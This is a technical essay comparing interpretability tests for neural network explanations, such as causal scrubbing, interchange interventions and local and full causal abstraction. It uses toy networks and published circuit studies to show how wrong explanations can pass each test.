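A run of the interchange test requires one pass through L and H for each source input, and one more for the base input with the swapped values. For a fixed number of sources, the amount of computation is proportional to the size of the graphs, as it is for LCA. Scrubbing has to compute every copy in the tree. If H has n intermediate steps, each receiving the input and all earlier steps, and the output receives all n, there are 2ⁿ − 1 paths from input to output. The four-node graph has two intermediate steps and three paths. With 10 steps there are 1,023 paths, and with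 20 there are over a million.

Redwood Research confirmed in reply to a reader that the computation causal scrubbing requires grows exponentially with the size of H in the worst case, and mentioned several efforts to fix this. Conmy and colleagues call scrubbing impractical for even somewhat complicated explanations. Their search algorithm, ACDC, uses scrubbing's criterion but considers only which edges matter. Each candidate is therefore quick to test, but a realistic model has many edges to try. Jenner and colleagues suggest tracing a small random part of the tree, but they don't know how much of the extra strictness this would preserve.

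The linear-time tests aren't exhaustive either, since researchers sample only a few of the possible interventions and hope these are enough.

### The partial order

As the previous section showed, every full causal abstraction passes both LCA and the interchange test. Jenner and colleagues thought there were probably no other implications between the tests, but had not written down counterexamples for every pair.

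Three small explanations are enough to compare the three practical tests. Two of them are the odd-and-even network and the network with M and N. The third is for a network whose single intermediate node holds only whether z1 is above 3. In the explanation, this node wrongly holds z1 itself, and the comparison to 3 comes afterwards. The outputs agree after every swap, and scrubbing only exchanges inputs with the same z1, so both tests accept the explanation. LCA rejects it because no value map can recover z1 from a yes or no.

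| Explanation | Full causal abstraction | Interchange test | LCA | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd and even, with a fault at B = 1 and C = 110 | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| One check is enough, though the network needs both | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| The node holds z1, though it only holds "above 3" | rejects | accepts | rejects | accepts |

Each of the three practical tests rejects an explanation that the other two accept, so no two of them can be ranked. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, however, ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest test, LCA in the middle and scrubbing as the most permissive. The odd-and-even network contradicts that order, because scrubbing rejects the explanation that LCA accepts.

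A full causal abstraction always passes causal scrubbing, an implication that Jenner and colleagues do not list. Full causal abstraction here means that H matches L for every value that could be written into the activations, so each step of H is right whatever values its parents hold. Scrubbing only runs these steps, starting from inputs on which L and H agree. At each node, the incoming activations translate to the values that H has on the assigned input, so the node's own activation does too. This holds at every node through to the output, so scrubbing cannot change the output.

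It no longer holds if we count only activations that some input produces, as in Lorenz and Tull's interchange abstraction. The odd-and-even network passes interchange abstraction but fails scrubbing. Jenner and colleagues may have had a similar restriction in mind, because they expect treeification to test activations that causal abstraction doesn't generate.

### What makes each test strict or loose

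| | Full causal abstraction | Interchange test | LCA | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes compared | every node of H | output only | every node, one step at a time | output only |
| Compared with | H | H | H | the network's ordinary output |
| Interventions allowed | any value at any node | activations from any inputs | activations from any inputs, for one step | activations from inputs that agree on the matching step of H |
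| Averaging | none, every case must match | errors averaged over runs | errors averaged over samples | outputs averaged first, then compared |
| Treeification | no | no | no | yes |

Comparing intermediate nodes makes a test stricter, as does treeification when the activations have to come from inputs. Causal scrubbing is looser in the other rows. It makes only swaps that should do no harm, so it can't test whether the network responds correctly when a step of H changes its value. It also allows errors to cancel in the average.

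Jenner regards these packages as largely historical accidents. For instance, whether to average before or after comparing has nothing to do with whether to treeify. Nitishinskaya similarly doesn't consider the restriction to harmless swaps fundamental to scrubbing, and suggests that nobody had got around to writing up a version without it. However, a reader of the original post who proposed swaps that ought to change the behaviour was told that these might take the network so far from its normal states that even a correct explanation would fail.

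### Stricter or more expressive

Jenner and colleagues call treeification the only way in which scrubbing is stricter than all the other methods. Nitishinskaya disagreed in the comments, saying it makes explanations more expressive. On a treeified graph, a researcher can claim that head 0 in layer 0 matters to head 5 in layer 1 and nowhere else. On the original graph, head 0 is a single node, so swapping its activation affects everything downstream.

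Nitishinskaya sees treeification as another way of rewriting a graph, and sees nothing special about the usual layout of a network, with heads as the units. Jenner agreed that treeification allows more precise explanations but doubted that rewriting in general does. If any graph with the same outputs is allowed, an explanation of the rewritten graph may no longer be a precise claim about the original computation. Redwood Research concedes something similar in its appendix, acknowledging that one could always rewrite the network as a lookup table of its outputs and that scrubbing isn't meant to rule this out.

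Both descriptions of treeification fit the definition of "stricter", which compares tests on the same explanation. With L and H fixed, treeification only adds swaps, and those swaps make the odd-and-even explanation fail. But treeification also allows explanations that can't be stated on the original graph, and the other tests give no results to compare for those explanations.

### Scrubbing as an abstraction with three variables

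In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues show that scrubbing is itself a case of causal abstraction, though the abstract model is not the researcher's H. It is a much smaller model, H*, with three variables:

- X is the input.
- Z is 0 on an ordinary run and 1 on a scrubbed run.
- Y is the output. If Z is 0, Y is whatever the network outputs on X. If Z is 1, Y is the behaviour that the circuit is supposed to be sufficient for.

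Every scrubbed run of L corresponds to setting Z to 1 in H*, whichever inputs the algorithm draws. If the behaviour persists in all scrubbed runs, H* is an exact abstraction of the network. Otherwise, the proportion of performance that remains measures how close H* is to being one.

H affects only the sampling, and none of its steps appear in H*. A perfect score therefore implies that H* is a causal abstraction, but not that H is. For example, the explanation that wrongly labels "above 3" as the digit itself passes scrubbing perfectly, although no value map exists for its only intermediate step.

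Geiger and colleagues' version of causal scrubbing is stricter than Redwood Research's. It draws a separate input for each unimportant connection, then scrubs everything upstream of that connection. It also counts how often the outputs agree run by run, so errors can't cancel out. An explanation that scores perfectly on Redwood's 2022 version can score lower on this one, so papers that report causal scrubbing results need to specify which version they used.

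## Toy networks whose wrong explanations pass

Anyone who builds a network by hand knows how it works, so they can write a deliberately wrong explanation and see which tests reject it. Researchers have done this with graphs of a few nodes. Every test accepts some wrong explanations, and we can trace why in graphs this small.

### Invented steps

The simplest case is a network whose output never changes. Suppose the input is a digit z1, and the only intermediate node, A, is 1 if z1 is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The output is True whatever the value of A. In the explanation H, the output is also always True, but A′ is True if z1 is even, which the network never computes.

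The interchange test accepts H because both outputs are True after every swap. Causal scrubbing accepts it because no swap can change the network's average output. LCA and full causal abstraction also compare A with A′, which requires a value map from A's activation to "even" or "odd". No such map exists, because A is 1 for both 4 and 5, so both tests reject H.

That rejection depends on A having lost the information needed for the invented step. If A held z1 − 3, a value map could add 3 and check whether the result is even. Both tests would then accept H, although only the value map checks for evenness and the network still never does.

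The rejection also depends on the value map leaving the input unchanged. Jenner and colleagues' definition of LCA fixes the map only at the output. If we may also choose the map at the input, we can translate every digit as 4. A′ then always receives an even number and returns True, and translating every activation of A as True makes each step consistent. LCA therefore needs an extra rule that fixes the map at the input. Full causal abstraction already includes this rule, because its condition requires running H on the same x as the network.

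Invented steps can also pass when the output varies. In Redwood Research's toy case, node C holds z3 and has no effect. Suppose we add a step C′, "z3 is a prime number", to the explanation, with an arrow to R′, which doesn't use it. All four tests accept this explanation. If C held only whether z3 is above 5, LCA and full causal abstraction would reject the explanation, because C would have the same value for 6 and 7 although only 7 is prime. The two tests that compare only outputs would still accept it.

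We could delete every step that H's output ignores, which would remove C′. Jenner and colleagues suggest favouring simpler explanations for this reason, but they don't know whether that would eliminate the difference between the output-only tests and full causal abstraction. Deleting ignored steps would not have caught the wrong claim in the earlier network with P and Q, because H's output there depends on Q′.

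### An explanation that stores everything

Adding the step C′ to H restricts the swaps that causal scrubbing can make. Node C could previously take its activation from any input, but now that input must match the original on whether z3 is prime.

Jenner and colleagues give an extreme case of this. Their H has a node for every node of L, and each node stores the values of all its parents. In the toy case, R′ then contains z1, z2 and z3. On the reference input (5, 6, 7), R could take any of 840 inputs under the correct explanation, but now only (5, 6, 7) itself agrees. Every draw gives the node the activation it already had, so the scrubbed run is identical to the ordinary run and the explanation gets a perfect score on any network.

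In this form, H fails the other tests simply because it outputs a collection of stored values, while the network outputs True or False. H passes the interchange test if its last step is changed to repeat the network's arithmetic on the stored values and output the answer. A swap then puts the source's numbers into H and the activation computed from those numbers into L, so their outputs always match.

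LCA and full causal abstraction still reject the repaired version if any activation has lost information, just as they rejected the earlier explanation that labelled "above 3" as the digit itself.

Redwood Research advises starting with very broad claims that fit the behaviour, then making them more specific while watching the score. A perfect score means little here unless the researcher also knows how much the explanation allowed to vary. Redwood Research tentatively considered limiting how far an explanation may reduce the entropy of the scrubbed inputs. The store-everything explanation would need the highest limit, since it leaves no randomness beyond the choice of the reference input.

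### Five copies and a vote

Jenner and colleagues built a five-node network to find out what the early papers missed by swapping only one step of H at a time. Each node checks whether 5 ≤ x ≤ 10, and the output is True if at least three of the five nodes are True. The explanation gives the nodes different jobs:

- Two nodes check whether x ≥ 5.
- Two nodes check whether x ≤ 10.
- One node checks whether 5 ≤ x ≤ 10.
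- The output is True if at least four of these are True.

On ordinary runs, the two graphs always agree. If x is between 5 and 10, all five steps of H are True. If x is 1, both "x ≥ 5" steps and the combined step are False, which leaves two True steps. If x is 18, both upper-bound steps and the combined step are False, which also leaves two.

The network and H also agree after any single swap. In the network, four of the five copies still hold the right answer, so the majority is unchanged. In H, if the base is between 5 and 10, at least four steps are still True after the swap. If the base is outside that range, three steps are False before the swap, so at most three can be True after one changes. Both outputs therefore remain correct for the base, and IIA is 100%.

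Two swaps at once are enough to expose the error. When the base input is 7 and both "x ≥ 5" nodes take their values from the input 1, three copies in the network are still True, so it outputs True. H also has three True steps, but it needs four to output True, so it outputs False.

LCA can reject H without any swaps. The node that supposedly checks "x ≥ 5" holds False on both 1 and 18, but the corresponding step in H is False on 1 and True on 18, so a value map would have to translate the same activation into two different values, which is impossible.

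Causal scrubbing rejects it too. Let D contain only the inputs 1, 7 and 18, all equally likely. The network outputs True on 7 alone, so its average output is 1/3. Scrubbing gives the following result for each reference input:

- **Reference 1.** The "x ≥ 5" steps are False, and only the input 1 agrees with that, so both of their nodes hold False. The combined step is also False. It can take its input from 1 or 18, and the node holds False on either. With three nodes at False, the output is False.
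- **Reference 18.** The two "x ≤ 10" steps are False, and only 18 agrees. Together with the combined step, they again make the output False.
- **Reference 7.** All five steps are True. Each "x ≥ 5" node takes its activation from 7 or 18, and each "x ≤ 10" node from 1 or 7. All four nodes therefore hold True with probability 1/2, independently of each other. Only 7 agrees with the combined step, so its node holds True.

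On reference 7, the majority needs at least two more True values from the four random nodes. Of their 16 equally likely combinations, 6 contain exactly two True values, 4 contain three and 1 contains four. The output is therefore True with probability 11/16, and the average over all references is

1/3 × 11/16 = 11/48 ≈ 0.23, compared with 1/3 ≈ 0.33 for the original network.

How bad the explanation looks depends on the score. If the label is the correct answer and each mistake has a loss of 1, the scrubbed network is wrong in 5/48 of runs. With shuffled labels, the error rate would be 4/9. The loss recovered is 77%, so a researcher with a pass mark of 75% would accept an explanation that misdescribes four of the five nodes.

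The choice of D also matters. If D contained only 1 and 7, scrubbing would accept the explanation. The activations of both "x ≥ 5" nodes and the combined node would then always match the reference, and three correct nodes are enough for the majority.

### Thousands of explanations for one trained network

These networks were all designed so that wrong explanations would pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether the same problem arises in trained networks, using ones small enough to list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. An explanation consisted of logic gates, such as AND and OR, and the neurons that supposedly carry them out.

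Eighty-five subgraphs still give all the right answers when the rest of the network is removed. Each subgraph has an average of 535.8 ways to assign a gate to every neuron so that each step is consistent with the one before, a condition close to LCA. Together, the 85 subgraphs have 45,543 such assignments.

They also started with two different algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that match the steps of each. This search found 159 non-redundant mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. Either algorithm could therefore have been published as the explanation of this network with a perfect score.

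Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of gate assignments rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates.

These counts probably overstate how much a strict test would accept. Méloux and colleagues score IIA separately for each variable, which can let a wrong explanation pass, as the five-copy network shows. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from the small random noise they added, so many different gates behave identically on all four. Méloux and colleagues propose criteria closer to full causal abstraction as one remedy.

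They also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network can use any explanation that works reliably, even if a different one would work equally well. But having both explanations would not settle which algorithm the network runs.

### Errors that cancel

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) reports the most thorough experiments on causal scrubbing with hand-built networks. The first covers a case where the method works. The network adds four digits in a fixed order, ((x0 + x1) + x2) + x3, and each explanation claims one of the 24 possible orders. The loss is the squared error of the sum.

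The explanation with the correct order had a scrubbed loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels. Swapping x0 and x1 made no difference, as expected, because the first step adds them. Other changes raised the loss, and it rose further the more steps an explanation got wrong, so for this network the scrubbed loss is a good measure of how wrong an explanation is.

The network in this experiment never makes a mistake, so no swap can improve its answers. When the original network does make mistakes, swaps can correct some of them. In another example, the task is again XOR, but the network returns the first bit. The explanation being tested is that it returns the second bit. Scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and draws the first at random, which makes the output random.

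| Input | Correct answer | Network's answer | Original error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing raises the error on two inputs and lowers it on the other two, leaving the average at 0.5. (In the experiment, the scrubbed loss was 0.51 because of sampling noise.) The other three tests reject the explanation because H and the network give different answers on 01 and 10 even without any intervention.

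Scheurer and colleagues describe this as 100% of the loss recovered, but the score isn't really defined here. Shuffled labels also give a loss of 0.5, so the network performs no better than chance and the formula divides zero by zero.

Their other example avoids this problem. The input is three digits followed by a number that is either 1 or −1, and the task is to add all four. The network adds them correctly but then adds 2, so it is always off by 2. The explanation claims that the last number doesn't matter, and scrubbing accordingly takes it from a random input:

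- In a quarter of runs, 1 becomes −1. The sum is then 2 too low before the network adds its 2, so the error is 0.
- In another quarter, −1 becomes 1, and the error is 4.
- In the remaining half, the number stays the same and the error is 2.

The average loss is still 2.0. With shuffled labels it is 6.0, so an explanation that leaves out one of the four inputs recovers 100% of the loss. The cancellation is exact only because the loss is the absolute error. With squared error, the loss would rise from 4 to 6, but shuffled labels would give 55.5. The explanation would still recover 96% of the loss, and few researchers would investigate further.

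Redwood Research had already described a case in which scrubbing improves a network's performance. The network receives a number and a game mode, EASY or HARD. It can either guess the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version that it can't compute, or answer "I don't know" for 0 points. In EASY mode, a right guess gains 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In HARD mode, a right guess gains 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The best policy is to guess in EASY mode, for an average of 0.5 points, and answer "I don't know" in HARD mode. If the modes are equally common, the network averages 0.25 points with this policy.

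The wrong explanation claims that the network gives its guess in EASY mode and the correct answer in HARD mode. On a HARD reference, scrubbing may use any input with the same value in H. Half the time this is another HARD input, and the network declines. The other half, it is an EASY input on which the network guesses the correct bit for the reference, which scores 10. HARD references therefore average 5, while the average for EASY references drops to 0.25, giving an overall average of 2.625. The network cannot compute the hash, but H contains the correct answers, and the choice of replacement inputs carries them to the output.

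Comparing 2.625 with 0.25 would reveal that something is wrong, provided the researcher also counts an improvement as a failure. The greater danger is an explanation that combines an improvement like this with an omission that worsens the result by the same amount, so the two cancel out.

Redwood Research gives a less artificial example of a gain, in which a network relies on a rule of thumb and has other parts that suppress the rule where it doesn't apply. If D contains only inputs where the rule applies, the suppressing parts only hurt the network's performance. An explanation that ignores them makes the rule look more effective than it is.

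Splitting up noise has a similar effect. Suppose an error term with variance 1 consists of two identical halves, which the network always adds together. If scrubbing draws the halves from different inputs, the variance of their sum falls to 1/2. The scrubbed network then has less noise than the original, which can hide a missing contribution somewhere else.

### Averages or single inputs

Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs, and say that researchers at Redwood Research had begun to do so. One of their readers suggested averaging the size of the change in loss on each input, so that increases and decreases can't cancel out. This detects the wrong explanation in both examples, since the average size of the change is 0.5 for the XOR network and 1 for the network that adds 2.

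Comparing the losses on each input would still miss errors that leave each loss the same. A reader of Redwood Research's appendix imagined a network that has learned sin(x), tested on data where the correct answer is always 0. A scrubbed network that outputs cos(x) can have the same average squared error. One that outputs −sin(x) would have the same squared error on every input, even though nearly all its outputs differ from the original network's. Comparing the scrubbed outputs directly with the original ones avoids this problem.

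An explanation can predict every output of a network and still be incomplete. An example from a reply to a reader is a network that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) in three separate components. An explanation that mentions only one sin(x) component predicts every output, but it omits the second sin(x) component and the −sin(x) component that cancels it.

Redwood Research's appendix describes a network that stores two features in one neuron, which produces the kind of noise that averaging is meant to tolerate. When both features are active, they interfere and the output is slightly off. The explanation splits the neuron's contribution into two clean signals and an unexplained error term. Scrubbing moves the interference to the wrong inputs, but it raises the loss by about as much overall, so the average loss hardly changes. An input-by-input comparison would show errors everywhere.

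One objection to this in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* was that if a node computes f plus a bit of g, the claim that it computes f is wrong, and the score should reflect that. The g part may have no net effect on this distribution but matter a lot on another.

A deterministic network contains no noise, so "noise" here can only mean variation that a researcher has decided not to explain. Whether that decision is reasonable depends on the question. The last number is irrelevant to why the adding network has an average error of 2, and the constant 2 is the whole answer. But an explanation of how the network computes its sums is wrong if it leaves out one of the four numbers. The average loss is relevant only to the first question. As Redwood Research notes in its reply about sin(x), researchers can choose what to measure, and someone who wants to know why a network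 matches sin(x) should measure its distance from sin(x).

### Choosing the worst replacements

Causal scrubbing chooses at random among the swaps an explanation permits. Buck Shlegeris, commenting on the work of Scheurer and colleagues, proposed choosing the permitted swaps that make the explanation look worst. He thought this was equivalent to letting an adversary add claims to the explanation, then scrubbing with the joint explanation, which permits a swap only if both the original explanation and the adversary's allow it. If the result changes a lot, the original explanation left out something important.

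This shows that the explanation of the hashing game is wrong. The adversary adds the claim that the game mode matters, so HARD inputs can replace only HARD inputs. The borrowed answers disappear, and the average falls from 2.625 back to 0.25.

But it doesn't help with the two cases of cancellation. In the adding network, the last number has only two possible values. An extra claim can either forbid or allow swaps between them, and the average error is 2 in both cases. A more elaborate claim that depends on the other digits can't change this, because random replacement within any group turns 1 into −1 exactly as often as it turns −1 into 1.

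Another commenter described a more aggressive version, which replaces all interchangeable values with the same one. If the last number is always 1, inputs that really end in −1 have an error of 4 and the others keep their error of 2, for an average of 3. A still harsher test picks the worst replacement separately for each input. Calculating all of these for the two wrong explanations gives:

| Average error | XOR network | Adding network |
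|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 0.5 | 2 |
| Permitted swaps at random | 0.5 | 2 |
| Random swaps, with the adversary's extra claims | 0.5 | 2 |
| One replacement for all interchangeable values | 0.5 | 3 |
| Worst replacement for each input | 1 | 3 |

Only the last test catches both. It also accepts the correct explanations, because the swaps they permit never change the output. One of the post's authors expected that using the worst experiment would remove the cancellation problem, but warned that a maximum is less smooth than an average and less informative about how wrong an explanation is. Using the maximum also brings back the difficulty with noise, because an adversary who may choose any error term will choose the most damaging one, and an explanation that rightly ignores interference will fail.

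Joint explanations face a further obstacle, according to Redwood Research: the adversary may want to rewrite the network's graph in a form incompatible with the original explanation's graph, and nobody had found a general way to combine the two. Redwood also suspects that no efficient test can reject every false explanation. It sees an explanation that passes as like an argument that has survived so far but that a later argument may still overturn. Shlegeris came to regret presenting scrubbing as a test of explanations. He now prefers to say that it works out a strong prediction from an explanation. If the prediction fails, that counts against the explanation, but a false explanation can also lead to true predictions.

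In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) also searched for worst cases in trained language models. For each of three published circuits, they replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from another prompt. They used KL divergence, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ, to measure how far the output moved from the full model's. For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, giving a million pairs.

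| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives an object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Name the next parameter in a description of Python code | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Complete a year with a later one | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst prompts for the name task had the usual form, in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, but the object was often a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active only in romantic contexts. In the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one replacement prompt, and the circuit tended to predict the parameter "file" from it. The circuit for years did much better, and its most likely answer matched the full model's even in its ten worst cases.

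Their test was harder than the one the circuits were built for, because everything in the replacement prompts could differ. Earlier work on the name task changed only the names and kept the same object and place. This difference may account for part of the high averages as well as the extremes. Like most circuit tests, theirs checks only which connections matter.

Random pairs of prompts, like random swaps, can miss a rarely used mechanism. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95% probability, but that bound doesn't cover the remaining 1% of pairs.

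## Two copies of one circuit and a simulated pendulum: local against end-to-end checks

An explanation can describe a mechanism correctly but leave out a second copy of it, or include every part of the network but get each step very slightly wrong. LCA tends to accept explanations with either fault because it checks one step at a time. The interchange test and causal scrubbing check end to end, by changing activations inside the network and examining only the output.

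### Averaging two copies

Suppose a network computes the same function f(x) at two nodes, A and B, and outputs their average. f(x) is 0 for half the inputs in D and 1 for the other half. The explanation H has one intermediate step, A′ = f(x), and outputs its value. The node map assigns A′ to A, so B has no counterpart in H. H matches the network's output on every ordinary run, since A and B both equal f(x) and so does their average.

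The interchange test rejects H. If we take a base with f = 0 and overwrite A from a source with f = 1, the network outputs (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, but H outputs 1. The outputs differ whenever the base and source have different values of f, which is half the time, so IIA is 50%. Full causal abstraction rejects H because of the same swap.

LCA's verdict depends on how we sample. A and A′ both compute f(x), so the value map for A must leave 0 and 1 unchanged, and only the output step can fail. If A and B share one input, they are both 0 or both 1, so their average equals A and LCA accepts H. If they have separate inputs, A can be 1 while B is 0. The network then computes 0.5, but under H it should compute 1. This happens in half of all draws, so LCA rejects H.

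For causal scrubbing, let the correct label be f(x) and the loss be the squared error, so the network's ordinary loss is 0. A has to take its activation from an input with the same f as the reference, so it always holds the right answer. B isn't in H and takes its activation from a random input, so it holds the right answer half the time. When B is wrong, the output is 0.5 and the squared error is 1/4.

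scrubbed loss = 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8

With shuffled labels, the output is off by 1 half the time, so the shuffled loss is 1/2.

loss recovered = (1/2 − 1/8) / (1/2 − 0) = 75%

The 75% depends on the loss function, so it doesn't measure how much of the network H covers. With absolute error, the same explanation would recover 50%. If the network averaged ten copies and H still named only one, H would recover 19% under squared error, and LCA with a shared input would still accept it.

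We can repair H in two ways, both of which Redwood Research allows when several components compute one feature. We can add a step B′ = f(x) and let H average the two steps, or we can merge A and B into a single node of L and keep the one-step H. All four tests accept either version, provided the value map for the merged node averages the pair. Merging gives a vaguer claim, that the pair as a whole carries f(x), and rules out any swap that changes one copy without the other. Whether H omits anything therefore depends partly on how we drew L.

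### States that no single input produces

H failed because of a state with A = 1 and B = 0, which never occurs on an ordinary run. Swaps create unusual states like this by combining activations from different inputs that are each normal but never occur together. A later node then computes its value from this combination, and the result may be a value that no input produces, such as 0.5. This value then affects everything further downstream.

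LCA with separate inputs does compute the 0.5, but only to compare it with H. It never passes the value on to the next step, which is why it accepted the earlier explanation that required only one of two checks. (LCA can be just as lenient about a circuit that is silent on all normal inputs.)

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that interventions normally produce unusual states. In their simple geometric example, a network's activations fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2 times as far from the centre as the edge of the disc. Enough swaps will produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. The three common intervention methods they tested all shifted the activations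 away from their natural distribution.

Such a shift is harmless if the next layer ignores it. Otherwise it can mislead, and may even make a wrong explanation look right. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, four activations feed three hidden units, and the network answers "yes" if the units sum to more than 0. Natural "yes" inputs activate the first or the second unit, and natural "no" inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between "yes" and "no" activations to a "no" input changes the answer to "yes", as intended. But for one of the two kinds of "no" input, this happens only through the third unit, which no natural input activates. Someone who checked only the output would take the result as confirmation.

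The altered state can also cause problems later. In an extended version of the network, another number describes the context. When that number is 0.8, the altered input gets a third answer, which no natural run produces at a value that low. Testing in a single context would miss this.

Grant and colleagues reduced the shift by penalizing it while searching for the directions that carry a variable. On synthetic data, this cut their measure of the shift from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 99%. They have no general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones, and they argue that whether a shift is harmful depends on the claim a researcher wants to support.

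### Everything that matters, or nothing that is absent

Jenner sees two aims behind the tests. End-to-end tests are meant to accept an explanation only if it contains every mechanism that matters for the output. They reject H for omitting B, but they allow invented steps that don't affect the output. LCA is meant to accept an explanation if it suffices to produce the output and contains no mechanism that the network lacks, so it allows B to be missing. Full causal abstraction pursues both aims, so it requires an explanation to include every mechanism that matters and no invented ones.

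The tests don't always achieve these aims. LCA can still accept invented steps, because a value map can do computation that the network never does. It also no longer accepts an explanation that omits one copy of the circuit once each parent has its own input.

Jenner has a more basic doubt about what "matters" means if we only want to explain behaviour on D. A and B never disagree there, so anyone who ignores B will still predict every output correctly. B makes a difference only if something changes A and leaves B alone, and no input in D does that. So unless we care about interventions for their own sake, it isn't obvious that the second copy matters.

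H is still wrong about the network's last step, because under H the output copies A′, whereas the network averages two nodes. As in the earlier case where H required only one of two checks, this error matters to someone who plans to overwrite activations, but not to someone predicting outputs on D.

The problem gets worse if the network combines its copies with OR. When both copies are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1. Under the philosopher David Lewis's basic test for causal dependence, an effect depends on a cause if it would not have occurred without that cause, so the output depends on neither copy. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability methods systematically miss causes that are each sufficient alone, for the same reason. The interchange test still catches an explanation that names only one copy, because H wrongly predicts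 that the output will change. A search that keeps only the parts whose removal changes the output has no such prediction to check against the result.

### Spare circuits in trained models

GPT-2 Small has spare parts of this kind. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how the model names the person who receives an object, and identified three attention heads, the "name movers", that copy the right name to the output. Knocking out all three reduced the margin by which the model favours the right name over the other one by only 5%, because other heads took over. The paper lists eight such backup heads, four of which closely resemble the originals. It suggests dropout as the cause, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

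Unlike the second copy in the averaging network, which always contributes, a backup contributes only when another part is switched off. Whether it hides that part's importance can depend on what we replace the part's activation with. Redwood Research describes an imaginary network that normally uses modules M1 and M2, but has learned through dropout to use M3 when M2 is switched off. If we set M2 to zero, the network uses M3 instead, so M2 looks unimportant. Performance drops if we give M2 an activation from another input, because the network then doesn't switch to M3.

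*Interpretability in the Wild* introduced a completeness criterion to detect omissions from a circuit. The circuit and the full model should still perform about equally well after any set of parts K is removed from both. If a circuit includes only one of two copies and K is that copy, the circuit is incomplete, because removing K leaves nothing in it while the other copy still works in the full model.

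There are too many possible sets K to try them all. For the published name circuit, testing random sets and whole classes of heads revealed only small gaps. A search that built up K one head at a time found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's score of 3.56. Measuring the circuit's ordinary performance would not have exposed this problem, since a smaller circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the model's score, while the fuller circuit was off by 0.46.

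Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain why searches tend to drop one of two copies. Suppose the output is A OR B, both nodes are 1 on the normal prompt, and both are 0 on an altered prompt. There are two ways to search:

- **Noising** starts from the normal run and inserts altered activations. Replacing A changes nothing, so the search discards A. Replacing B as well changes the output, so it keeps B.
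- **Denoising** starts from the altered run and restores normal activations. Restoring either node alone brings the output back to 1, so the search keeps both.

With AND, by contrast, noising finds both necessary parts, but denoising can miss one. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two searches. When the nodes' effects add up, as in the averaging network, either search can find both nodes. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on language models, OR connections typically joined backup paths for the same function.

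Some tasks seem to have no spare circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found circuits for the concept of animacy in four models, removed their edges and repeated the search on what remained. The original circuits scored at least 0.85 for faithfulness, but no replacement scored above 0.0005. The paper notes that a backup could still be spread over many edges or show up only on other data. A second circuit that shared some edges with the first would also have been hard to find, because removing those edges would have damaged it.

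### When local steps are worth keeping

Someone who wants to edit or prune a model needs to know which parts change the output, and an explanation that omits a backup will mislead them. Mueller agrees that output effects may be enough for this purpose but recommends keeping at least some local dependencies if the goal is to understand how a model will generalize.

Local and end-to-end checks can disagree, as an example from the philosophy of causation shows. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it. A method that keeps only what affects the final outcome would leave out the boulder, and the ducking would have no explanation.

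Mueller found a similar gap in a published circuit for how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. The circuit contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with nothing leading into it. Mueller then made this feature, instead of the model's output, the target of the search and found a chain of earlier features. Some detect particular numbers, later ones detect lists of numbers, and even later ones detect increasing sequences. The search also found features for numbers inside citations, which may only reflect the dataset. Keeping every local dependency would soon make the explanation too large to read.

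### A pendulum with fewer digits

In Jenner's other example, L simulates a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its motion is chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting position grow rapidly. L uses 64-bit numbers. H does exactly the same calculation, leaving nothing out, but uses 32-bit numbers, which store fewer digits. The value maps round each 64-bit number to the nearest 32-bit one.

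If passing requires a perfect score, LCA and full causal abstraction both reject H, since rounding before a step and rounding after it don't always give the same result. They differ in how much error they measure, because LCA measures the error at each step from a fresh start and adds up the results, while an end-to-end test lets each error pass through all the later steps.

For a rough illustration, let each step add an error of 2⁻²⁴, about the size of a 32-bit rounding error for numbers between 1 and 2, and let each later step double whatever error it receives. (A real simulation would need many small steps for an error to double.) The end-to-end error after n steps is then

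2⁻²⁴ × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹) = (2ⁿ − 1) × 2⁻²⁴.

| Steps | Sum of local errors | End-to-end error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000006 |
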